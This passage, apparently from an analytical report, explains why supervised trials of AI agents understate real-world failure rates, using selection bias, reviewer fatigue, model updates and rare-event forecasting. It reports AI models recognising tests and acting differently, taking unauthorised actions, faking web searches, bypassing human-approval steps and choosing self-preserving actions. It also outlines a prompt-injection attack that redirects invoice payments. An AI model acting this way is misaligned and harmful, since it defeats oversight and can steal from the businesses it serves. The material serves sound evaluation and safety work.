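Firms and authorities usually keep the most dangerous tasks out of a trial, as the Utah pilot does with some drugs. This lowers the incident rate because the remaining mistakes do less damage. It also lowers the failure rate if the dangerous tasks are the difficult ones. Suppose foreign-currency payments make up 10% of a company's payments, and the agent would fail on 11% of them and on 1% of the rest. The agent's overall failure rate is 2%, but a trial that excluded foreign-currency payments would show 1%.

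More domestic payments would make the 1% more precise but would give no information about foreign ones. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, calls the missing condition "external overlap": every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the sample. Reweighting the trial data can't help here, because the data include no foreign payments to give more weight to.

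A trial can also contain unusually difficult tasks. Many companies already have simple software that pays standard invoices. If such a company gives the agent only the invoices this software rejects, the agent may fail far more often than it would on all the company's invoices.

The last selection happens inside the trial, when the agent hands a case to a person. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 invoices, pays 800 itself and makes eight mistakes. Its failure rate is 1.0% of the invoices it handled. If it would also have failed on 20 of the 200 it handed over, its rate on all 1,000 would be 2.8%. The 1.0% rate applies to a company that will keep the same arrangement after release. If the agent performs as it did in the trial, a company that plans to cut handovers will have a rate between 1.0% and 2.8%.

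Handing some cases to a person can leave the agent with the harder ones. For example, a rule might send every payment above £5,000 to an accountant, and those could be clean invoices from large, well-organised suppliers. The agent would then keep the small, messy invoices, and would fail more often on them than on the full set. The company should report how many cases the agent handed over and why, since the failure rate on the remaining cases doesn't show either.

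### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error that selection causes in an average. Applied to a trial, it is:

trial mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population's tasks that the trial includes, and σ is the standard deviation of outcomes across the population's tasks. If each task counts as 1 when the agent fails and 0 when it succeeds, the means are failure rates and σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the population's failure rate. The correlation between failure and inclusion in the trial, across all tasks in the population, is ρ. It is negative if the trial tends to leave out tasks that the agent would fail.

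The formula follows from the definition of an average. The difference between the two means equals the covariance between inclusion and failure, divided by f. The covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for included tasks and 0 for the others. Dividing by f gives the formula.

Suppose a company will process a million payments and its trial includes 10,000 of them, so f is 1%. The agent's true failure rate is 2%, which makes σ equal to 0.14. If ρ is −0.005, the error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.14, or about −0.7 percentage points. The trial shows a failure rate of about 1.3%.

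A correlation of −0.005 sounds negligible, but the underlying counts look quite different:

| | All payments | Payments in the trial | Share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would fail | 20,000 | 130 | 0.65% |
| Agent would succeed | 980,000 | 9,870 | 1.01% |

Payments the agent would get wrong were about 35% less likely to enter the trial than payments it would get right. Two of the stages described above, each lowering the rate by a fifth, would produce about the same gap. The correlation, ρ, is small because the trial includes so few of the payments. It would be only about −0.014 even if the trial excluded every payment the agent would get wrong.

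The trial's size gives false reassurance. With 130 failures in 10,000 payments, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 1.5% and misses the true rate of 2%. A random sample of m payments has a mean squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared selection error and solving for m gives:

m = f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With these figures m is about 400, so the 10,000 payments give as much information about the population's failure rate as 400 randomly chosen ones. Recruiting another 10,000 payments in the same way would give a narrower interval around the same 1.3%. Meng warns that more data of this kind makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

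Meng compared a large survey with the actual votes in the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as informative as a random sample of 400. He could estimate ρ because the election revealed the true result. A company running a trial doesn't know the failure rate on the tasks it left out, and it can't assume that its ρ matches an election's. But it can use the identity to calculate how strong the selection would have to be to change its decision. If ρ were +0.005 because the trial had attracted difficult payments, the same agent would show a failure rate of 2.7%.

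The identity is exact, but it assumes that each task has the same outcome inside and outside the trial. Meng's version of this condition is that the recorded values can be trusted. If the company counts incidents, a payment that the accountant blocks breaks the assumption, because the same payment could cause a loss without her. The problem is smaller if the company counts failures when the agent submits a payment, before she intervenes.

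### Early sites in energy and medicine

Allcott measured the effect of site selection directly. He studied Opower, a company that mailed households energy-saving tips and a comparison of their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised experiments with 58 electricity suppliers, covering 8.6 million households. Each experiment had a control group that received no mailings, so its result was reliable for its own site.

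He used the first ten sites, with about 508,000 households, to predict the average result at the next 101. The reports reduced electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by 1.26% at the later ones, so the early results overstated the later effect by about a third. He calculated that predictions based on the early sites would overstate the first year's savings from a nationwide programme by $560 million to $920 million.

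Adjusting for differences between households didn't solve the problem. One method gave an estimate of about 1.7%, and the other gave about 1.9%, which was further from the truth than the unadjusted figure. The second method raised the estimate because more homes at the later sites had electric heating, and those homes had responded strongly at the first ten sites. Predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the actual results.

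Several kinds of selection contributed. Suppliers in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Many suppliers began with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save. For-profit suppliers tended to join later and saw smaller effects. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 suppliers to find their first ten, so the early sites were the ones willing to take part.

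Opower measured a benefit, so the size of its error can't be used to estimate how far an AI trial will understate failures. Allcott cites a medical case that is closer, because the outcome was death. In the 1990s, two large trials tested surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck. They admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low previous death rates, a readiness test much like the FCA's. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

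Allcott found that US hospitals that host trials had lower death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia than other US hospitals. But they also had higher rates of complications and of conditions that patients acquired in hospital, possibly because their patients were sicker. A regulator therefore can't assume that the best-equipped sites will report the fewest incidents.

Detecting this kind of bias requires many sites and many people at each. In an earlier evaluation of US job training, researchers approached 200 sites and 16 agreed to take part. With an average of 270 people per site, they couldn't even rule out that the training had the same effect everywhere. AI trials are even less able to detect the bias, since the FCA's two groups contain 14 firms testing different products, and comparing early and late sites requires the same product at both.

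### What a deliberately selective trial can claim

Firms and authorities have good reasons to select which firms, users and tasks enter a trial. Someone could lose money or be injured if an untested agent handled the hardest cases first, and a more representative failure rate wouldn't justify that. Under EU AI Act rules, an authority that allows real-world testing in a sandbox must agree with the participants on safeguards to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Allcott considers it rational to start with the most responsive households when capacity is limited or the effect is uncertain, but he objects to applying the early results everywhere else.

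Protection is therefore a reason to run a narrow trial, but a narrow trial limits what the firm may claim afterwards. Under the 2026 guidelines on AI evaluation trials, each study should state the population, task, organisation and AI system for which its findings should hold. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If the firm has data on 10,000 domestic payments and none on foreign ones, its claim about all payments is unsupported, however precise the domestic estimate is. The paper also argues that a regulatory sandbox can document a supervised pilot but can't by itself provide assurance that a system is safe to deploy.

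The company could accurately state that its agent failed on 1.3% of domestic payments below £5,000 for customers who volunteered. If it first releases the agent with the same limits on currency and amount, most of the difference between the trial and the release disappears. It can then add foreign payments under supervision and count failures on those payments separately.

Once the company and the authority have decided which customers and payments are safe enough to include, the company can still invite customers at random from that group instead of waiting for volunteers. Some will refuse, and the company should record how many. It can also do a shadow run on a random sample of the payments it excludes. In the earlier example, a sample of 500 foreign-currency payments should produce about 55 failures, enough to show that the trial's 1% failure rate doesn't apply to them.

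## What changes when supervision ends

Meng's identity assumes that a task has the same outcome inside and outside the trial. Even if the invoice company eliminates selection bias by testing its agent on a random sample of all its payments, the trial's failure rate will be too low if the agent later fails more often on the same kinds of payment. The agent may act differently under observation, the people around it may become less careful, or the developer may change the product. Wide release also attracts attackers who had no reason to target a trial.

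### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

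*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use in a new set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, if it answers honestly.

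In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in tests and in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

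A model may also show signs of recognising a test without writing anything about it. For Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained one copy of Claude to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description, which let them score the descriptions. The descriptions can contain invented details, so the percentages in the last two rows below are rougher than the others.

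| Measure | Setting | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | Six groups of tests | 98.9–100% |
| | Real conversations | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2's reasoning mentions an alignment test | Tests for scheming | 26.8% |
| | Real conversations | 0.018% |
| Claude's internal activity suggests awareness of a test | Coding benchmark | 26% |
| | Real conversations | Under 1% |

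In another Anthropic test, where Claude could delete important files, the descriptions suggested awareness in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six models whose internals are open to researchers. A simple linear measure of each model's internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal measure hardly predicted which responses did contain one. A company therefore can't rule out evaluation awareness by searching the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test.

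### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples. Samples with awareness contained less deception when all test environments were pooled, but Apollo Research found no consistent relationship within individual environments. Some environments apparently produced both more awareness and less deception, which is enough to create the overall correlation.

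Experiments that alter a model's internal activity provide more direct evidence. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of being tested had improved some of its results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises a related concern about training against scheming. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, this training reduced covert actions but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may disappear outside tests.

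A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than it would in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it saw the environment as fake and saw an opening for an unauthorised action, which it then took. In other cases with similar signs, it behaved well. Most of these examples came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic selected them from transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, so they are evidence that both patterns occur but can't be used to estimate how common either is.

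The uncertainty has already affected safety assessments. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to formally assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### Real tasks under review

None of these measurements comes from a supervised trial of an agent doing real work, and real tasks should lack many of the cues that identify a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests because of obvious features such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py", neither of which appears in a genuine invoice from a regular supplier.

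But models can also mistake real work for a test. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real coding sessions, and the models answered "test" about half the time. The much lower figure of 5.4% for GPT-5.2 came from ChatGPT conversations and a different question, so it may not apply to agents.

If an agent mistakes real tasks for tests equally often during a trial and after release, these mistakes do not bias the trial's estimate of its failure rate. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of the tasks it treats as tests and 3% of the others. If it treats 30% of tasks as tests during the trial and 10% after release, its failure rate will be 2.4% in the trial and 2.8% afterwards. If the share is 30% in both periods, the failure rate will be 2.4% in both.

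Supervision can give the agent cues that would disappear after release, such as messages that a reviewer has approved its payments or instructions that mention a pilot. To measure their effect, the company could review every payment but hide the review from the agent for a random half. It would then compare the two groups' failure rates at submission, before the accountant intervenes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, it would need about 3,800 payments in each group.

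Even that experiment would provide little evidence about the most serious misconduct, because agents may suspect a test mainly in the few tasks that give them an opportunity to commit it. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned alignment tests far more often in scenarios designed to tempt it than in ordinary conversations. An agent that finds an unprotected password during a trial may be more likely to suspect a test than it would be during a routine task.

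### How reviewers and users change

People often behave differently when they know someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. An accountant who expects her managers to read the trial's log has a reason to check each payment carefully. A year later, perhaps nobody reads the log, and she has seen thousands of payments go through without trouble.

Attention can fall much sooner than that. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. The agent asked for permission before running commands, and one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring.

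Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people over time. The testers also had no real project to protect. Still, the result suggests that knowing about an evaluation isn't enough to keep people alert for a whole session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

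Such a decline increases harm by a larger proportion when the reviewer was very good during the trial. If the share of errors caught falls from 17% to 5%, the number that get through rises by about a seventh. If it falls from 95% to 83%, also a drop of 12 percentage points, the number that get through more than triples.

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent had to ask before each action, but users could approve everything automatically.

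| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they check its actions in advance, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, an interruption rate that rises with experience doesn't mean the agent is getting worse. Some users may also have preferred automatic approval from the start but taken time to change the setting. And users who reach 750 sessions could differ from those who don't, because people who distrust the agent may stop using it.

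The figures describe one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, so people in other jobs, such as accountants, may change their habits at a different pace. But a short trial with new users can easily miss the change. Suppose an agent causes one incident per 1,000 sessions when users approve each action and three per 1,000 with automatic approval. If the share of sessions with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, the overall incident rate rises from 1.4 to 1.8 per 1,000, even if the agent and the tasks stay the same.

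Tasks may also change, since people who trust an agent can give it more to do. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Human involvement also seems to be lower on complex tasks. In a sample of actions by other companies' agents, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones.

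A company can look for these changes by continuing some measurements after the trial. For example, it can plant a few errors each month and record the share of payments that the accountant opens before approving. If she still catches 70% of the planted errors after six months, the trial's supervised rate is easier to defend.

### New models, prompts, tools and permissions

A trial measures a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions, which can change quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated classifier decides whether most actions can go ahead, instead of the user. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. A trial that ended in July would have measured a different safeguard from the one many users had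 in September.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This supports the change of default, but both percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

A new model can behave better in some ways and worse in others. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task, but slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass a step that required human approval. An overall safety score could hide that difference, which would matter a great deal to a company that relies on the accountant's approval.

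Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, 11 of the 20 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. An earlier release, GPT-5.1, had introduced a new problem the researchers call "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate of this problem could not have been estimated from data on the previous model, however much was collected.

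Rates also changed while the same model was in use. For a typical category, they varied more within one deployment than from one deployment to the next, although OpenAI had updated its instructions to the model during these periods. A model's name therefore doesn't fully identify the version, so the log should also record the instructions, tools and permissions in force for each task. It should record which model took each action, because Fable 5.1's safeguards can switch a conversation to another model partway through.

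### When to pool results from different versions

Suppose the invoice company completes 1,000 payments without an incident but uses five versions of the agent, for 200 payments each. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 0.30% if the versions are treated as one agent, but about 1.5% for each version if they are treated separately. To lower each version's bound to 0.30%, the company would need about 1,000 incident-free payments per version, or 5,000 in total.

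The pooled figure is still a valid bound on the average rate of the five versions. But the company will release only the last one, and its rate could be much higher than the average. If the first four versions never cause an incident and the fifth causes incidents in 1.5% of payments, the average is 0.3%. The fifth would still have about a 5% chance of completing its 200 payments without an incident.

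Pooling trials from before and after a change requires evidence that the change did not affect the kind of event being counted. Sometimes the nature of the change provides that evidence. A new font in the accountant's review screen won't alter which account the agent pays, though it could conceivably affect what she notices. A new model, a rewritten instruction or permission to add suppliers could change the agent's behaviour directly, so the company should start a new count unless it has other evidence.

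Similar failure rates are weak evidence that two versions of an agent are equally reliable, unless the samples are large. Suppose the accountant blocks 12 wrong payments out of 500 from the old version and 11 out of 500 from the new one. The 95% interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a fall of about 2.0 percentage points to a rise of about 1.6. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a much worse agent. Seeing no incidents under either version is even weaker evidence that their incident rates are the same.

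The company can get more evidence by running the new version on saved tasks from the trial. Williams and colleagues did this with conversations from a previous model, keeping each conversation up to a user's message and generating a new reply with the next model. For GPT-5.4, this simulation gave a better forecast than assuming no change for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Overall, they found no evidence that the simulation was better than assuming no change.

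This mixed result suggests that a company should decide for each kind of failure whether to pool. A change that leaves the rate of duplicate payments alone may still increase payments to the wrong supplier. The saved tasks must also behave like real ones. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but occurred in 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which the researchers consider fixable. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

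Partial pooling is a compromise in which the company might give each of the 800 earlier payments half the weight of a current one. It would then have the equivalent of 600 payments and an upper bound of about 0.50%. Statisticians call this a power prior. The weight is a judgement about how similar the versions are, so the company should choose it before seeing the results and show how the bound changes with other weights.

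Keeping incidents from earlier versions in the count is cautious, as with failures before a repair, as long as the latest version is no worse. Adding incident-free records from earlier versions is optimistic because it assumes that nothing important has become worse since.

### More users and more agents

A trial with 50 users has a 95% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in 1,000 of the eventual users. After release to 100,000 people, about 100 users will belong to that group. They might run businesses with two currencies on the same invoice, or paste customers' emails into the agent's instructions. The trial's upper bound applies to the average incident rate across users, so this group's rate could still be very high.

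Other problems occur only when many agents are in use. Suppose a supplier starts using an agent that resends an invoice with a new reference number whenever payment is late. The company's agent may treat each copy as a new bill and pay all of them. A trial in which people sent every invoice would never have produced this loop. In AISI's cybersecurity runs, agents similarly found and used accounts that earlier agents had left online.

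The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. Most pairs will never interact, but a failure rate per payment measured in a trial with one agent provides no information about the pairs that do.

Scale can also turn one fault into many incidents at once. If a bank changes its payment form and 1,000 companies use the same agent, all 1,000 companies may send money to the wrong place on the same morning. The average failure rate over a year might match the trial's, but the bank and the regulator would have to deal with 1,000 losses in a day.

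### Attackers respond to the prize

The rate of incidents caused by attacks is the number of attempts per task multiplied by the share that succeed. We may learn almost nothing about the number of attempts from a supervised trial, because attackers choose their targets.

An attacker could hide instructions in an invoice to make the agent pay a different account, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose the attack costs €20,000 to develop, works on 1% of the companies that receive the invoice, and brings in €5,000 per successful theft. The expected gain is €50 per company, so the attack is profitable only if it can reach more than 400 companies. With 50 companies in the trial, the attacker would expect to lose €17,500 and would have no financial reason to try. With 100,000 companies after release, the expected profit is nearly €5 million.

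The absence of attacks in such a trial does not show that the agent can resist them. The agent is equally vulnerable during the trial and after release, and only what an attacker can gain changes. Applying the rule of three to the trial's payments would be a mistake because the rule assumes a constant event rate. More payments from the same 50 companies would lower the calculated bound without changing the attacker's decision after release.

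A company can separately measure how often attacks succeed by paying people to attack the agent, as in the adversarial test of Doctronic, the system used in the Utah prescription pilot. Trajectory Labs did this for Anthropic, making ten attempts at each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios. No attempt succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the automatic-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 19.03% with full access and no automatic review.

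Zero successes in 720 attempts would give an upper bound of 0.42% if the attempts were independent, but the ten attempts at each scenario have much in common. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper bound of about 4% on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a criminal could optimise attacks directly against the current one.

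Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The attacker can then reuse the method that worked, so the success rate may jump. Defenders can also learn from successful attacks. After Apollo Research shared some that had worked against auto mode's classifier, Anthropic improved the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real traffic, since the testers had designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

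The company can also limit how much an attacker can gain. If it caps each automatic payment at €500, the attack in the example is profitable only when it can reach more than 4,000 companies. That gives the company time to release the agent more widely and watch for attempts before it raises the cap.

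## Estimating harms too rare to appear in a trial

If an agent completes 1,250 tasks without a severe incident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.24% on the rate of such incidents. At a million tasks a month, that rate would mean 2,400 severe incidents a month. Lowering the upper bound to one a month would require about three million tasks without a severe incident.

Few supervised trials could be that large, so a tighter estimate has to draw on other evidence. The company can count milder events that sometimes turn into severe ones, or measure how close the agent came to failing on each task and extrapolate to worse cases.

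### Precursors and their ratio to severe events

A precursor is an event, such as a near miss, that happens more often than a severe one and sometimes leads to it. If precursors occur at rate r and a share q of them become severe, the severe rate is r × q. Suppose 25 of the 1,250 payments the invoice agent submits are wrong, or 2%, and one in 1,000 wrong payments leads to a loss above €100,000. The severe rate is then 0.002% of payments, or 20 severe losses a month if the agent handles a million payments a month.

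The company can't get a useful estimate of q from the trial. Even if the accountant had let all 25 wrong payments through and none had caused a severe loss, the 95% upper bound on q would be about 11%. Multiplying that by 2% gives 0.23%, almost the same as the bound the company started with.

The company could instead estimate q from its own history. Suppose its clerks made 8,000 wrong payments over ten years, and eight of them caused severe losses. Chance variation in those eight losses alone gives a range of about 9 to 39 severe losses a month. The company must also assume that the agent's mistakes are as likely to cause severe losses as the clerks' were, which requires both to have similar causes. If the clerks mostly mistyped small amounts and the agent mostly pays forged invoices, the clerks' q doesn't apply to the agent.

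The best-known ratio of this kind comes from Herbert Heinrich, who studied workplace accidents in the 1930s. He concluded from roughly 50,000 incidents that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 events without injury. Many safety managers inferred that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

An article from the American Society of Safety Professionals says nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his original data are unavailable. Other critics dispute the assumption that minor and serious injuries share causes. Thomas Krause, chairman of the safety firm BST, said in a talk reported by The Safety Mag that minor injuries had fallen steadily over ten years while serious injuries and deaths had not changed. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former safety director at General Motors recalls that the hazards that killed workers there were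 unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested the idea on more than 25,000 US mines over 13 years. Mines with more non-fatal incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next, and the link was stronger for more severe injuries. However, this ordering by severity depended on how the researchers categorized injuries. Another ASSP article confirms that severe injuries are rarer than minor ones but finds that the ratio varies between companies. Precursors can therefore warn of severe events, but one company's ratio doesn't reliably predict how many another should expect.

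Fixing common failures can also make the estimate misleading. Suppose the company stops the agent from confusing suppliers with similar names, and wrong payments fall from 25 to 5 in 1,250. With q unchanged, the estimate drops from 20 severe losses a month to four. But if the severe losses all come from forged invoices, the true figure is still 20. The company would do better to count only failures that could have caused a severe loss, such as large payments to unverified accounts, although this would leave fewer events to count.

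### Extrapolating the tail of a risk score

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A count of failures does not fully capture this information, because a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will probably pass a single test, but it is a thousand times more likely to comply than one that complies once in a million.

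They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to find the score that one query in 10,000 or 100,000 would exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

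For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The line through these two points gives the other values in the table.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no failures, but its results can be used to predict that a million queries would include one that fails about once in 18 attempts. The same curve can be used to estimate the chance of at least one failure in n queries, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i fails. As with repeated attacks, this chance can be high even if every individual probability is low.

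Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets, and compared their method with one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

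| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the tail method's forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. The share within a factor of ten was 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The tail method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

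The forecasts covered sets up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. For a trial of 1,250 tasks, that would be about 1.25 million tasks, or five weeks of use at a million tasks a month. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend further, but they had no larger sets to check them against.

The researchers also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, which is when a company most needs a forecast. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, so the result is only indirect evidence about how agents act.

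To get the score the method requires for each payment, the invoice company could rerun each of the 1,250 saved invoices 100 times in a copy of its system and record how often the agent chose the wrong account. This would take 125,000 runs, or fewer if the company stopped early on clearly safe invoices, since only the highest scores affect the line. The method would forecast wrong payments, and the company would still need to estimate how many of them would cause severe losses.

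### Later tests and improvements

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a less favourable result on real prompts. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word when given prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. The tail method under-predicted the highest probability for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had generated their queries for each substance from a single instruction, so these may have been more alike than real users' queries.

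Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts. One part is noise, because the ten highest scores vary from sample to sample. With ten scores, this noise tends to make the forecast too high. Another part arises if the true tail curves away from the line, which can raise or lower the forecast. A third arises when the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of input that occurs after release, which always lowers the forecast.

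A test can be too small to include rare, dangerous situations that the agent will meet in deployment. One study examined this problem in an agent that moves through a grid towards a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test of 96 layouts usually included none of these, while a simulated deployment of 1,920 layouts included about three, so the forecast was usually based on the safe layouts alone.

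Their remedy is to train the agent so that its worst results are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly used a small set of tasks to forecast the worst results in a large one, and adjusted the agent to reduce the error. This cut the squared forecast error on new layouts by a factor of 14, while training the agent only to perform better cut it by a factor of 15. After a further statistical correction, the factors were 52 for the first method and 26 for the second. The first method needs many examples of the rare cases during training, and a company that rents its agent from a developer usually can't retrain it this way. The experiment also used a small grid, which is much simpler than the setting of an agent with access to a bank account.

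*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model still produces a failure that its developer trained it to avoid. The method reverses the effect of that training until the failure becomes common, measures the rate there, and uses the model's word probabilities to calculate the rate in the original model. In one test, the failure was writing code that could leak a secret through its running time. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. With about 1,000 checked outputs, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. It requires access to both versions of the model and a definition of the failure in advance.

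Neither method predicts how many users will try to cause a failure. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that to give the rate of violations across all users, forecasts based on the volume of use must also specify what share of users are hostile.

### Failures whose cause never appeared

Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is a forgery sent from a supplier's hacked email account. The agent pays half of these forgeries, and each payment causes a severe loss. A trial of 1,250 invoices has an 88% chance of containing no such forgery. In that case, none of the near misses would involve a forgery of this kind, and the highest risk scores would all come from genuine invoices. After release, a million invoices a month would include about 100 of these forgeries and lead to about 50 severe losses, even if the company had applied either method carefully.

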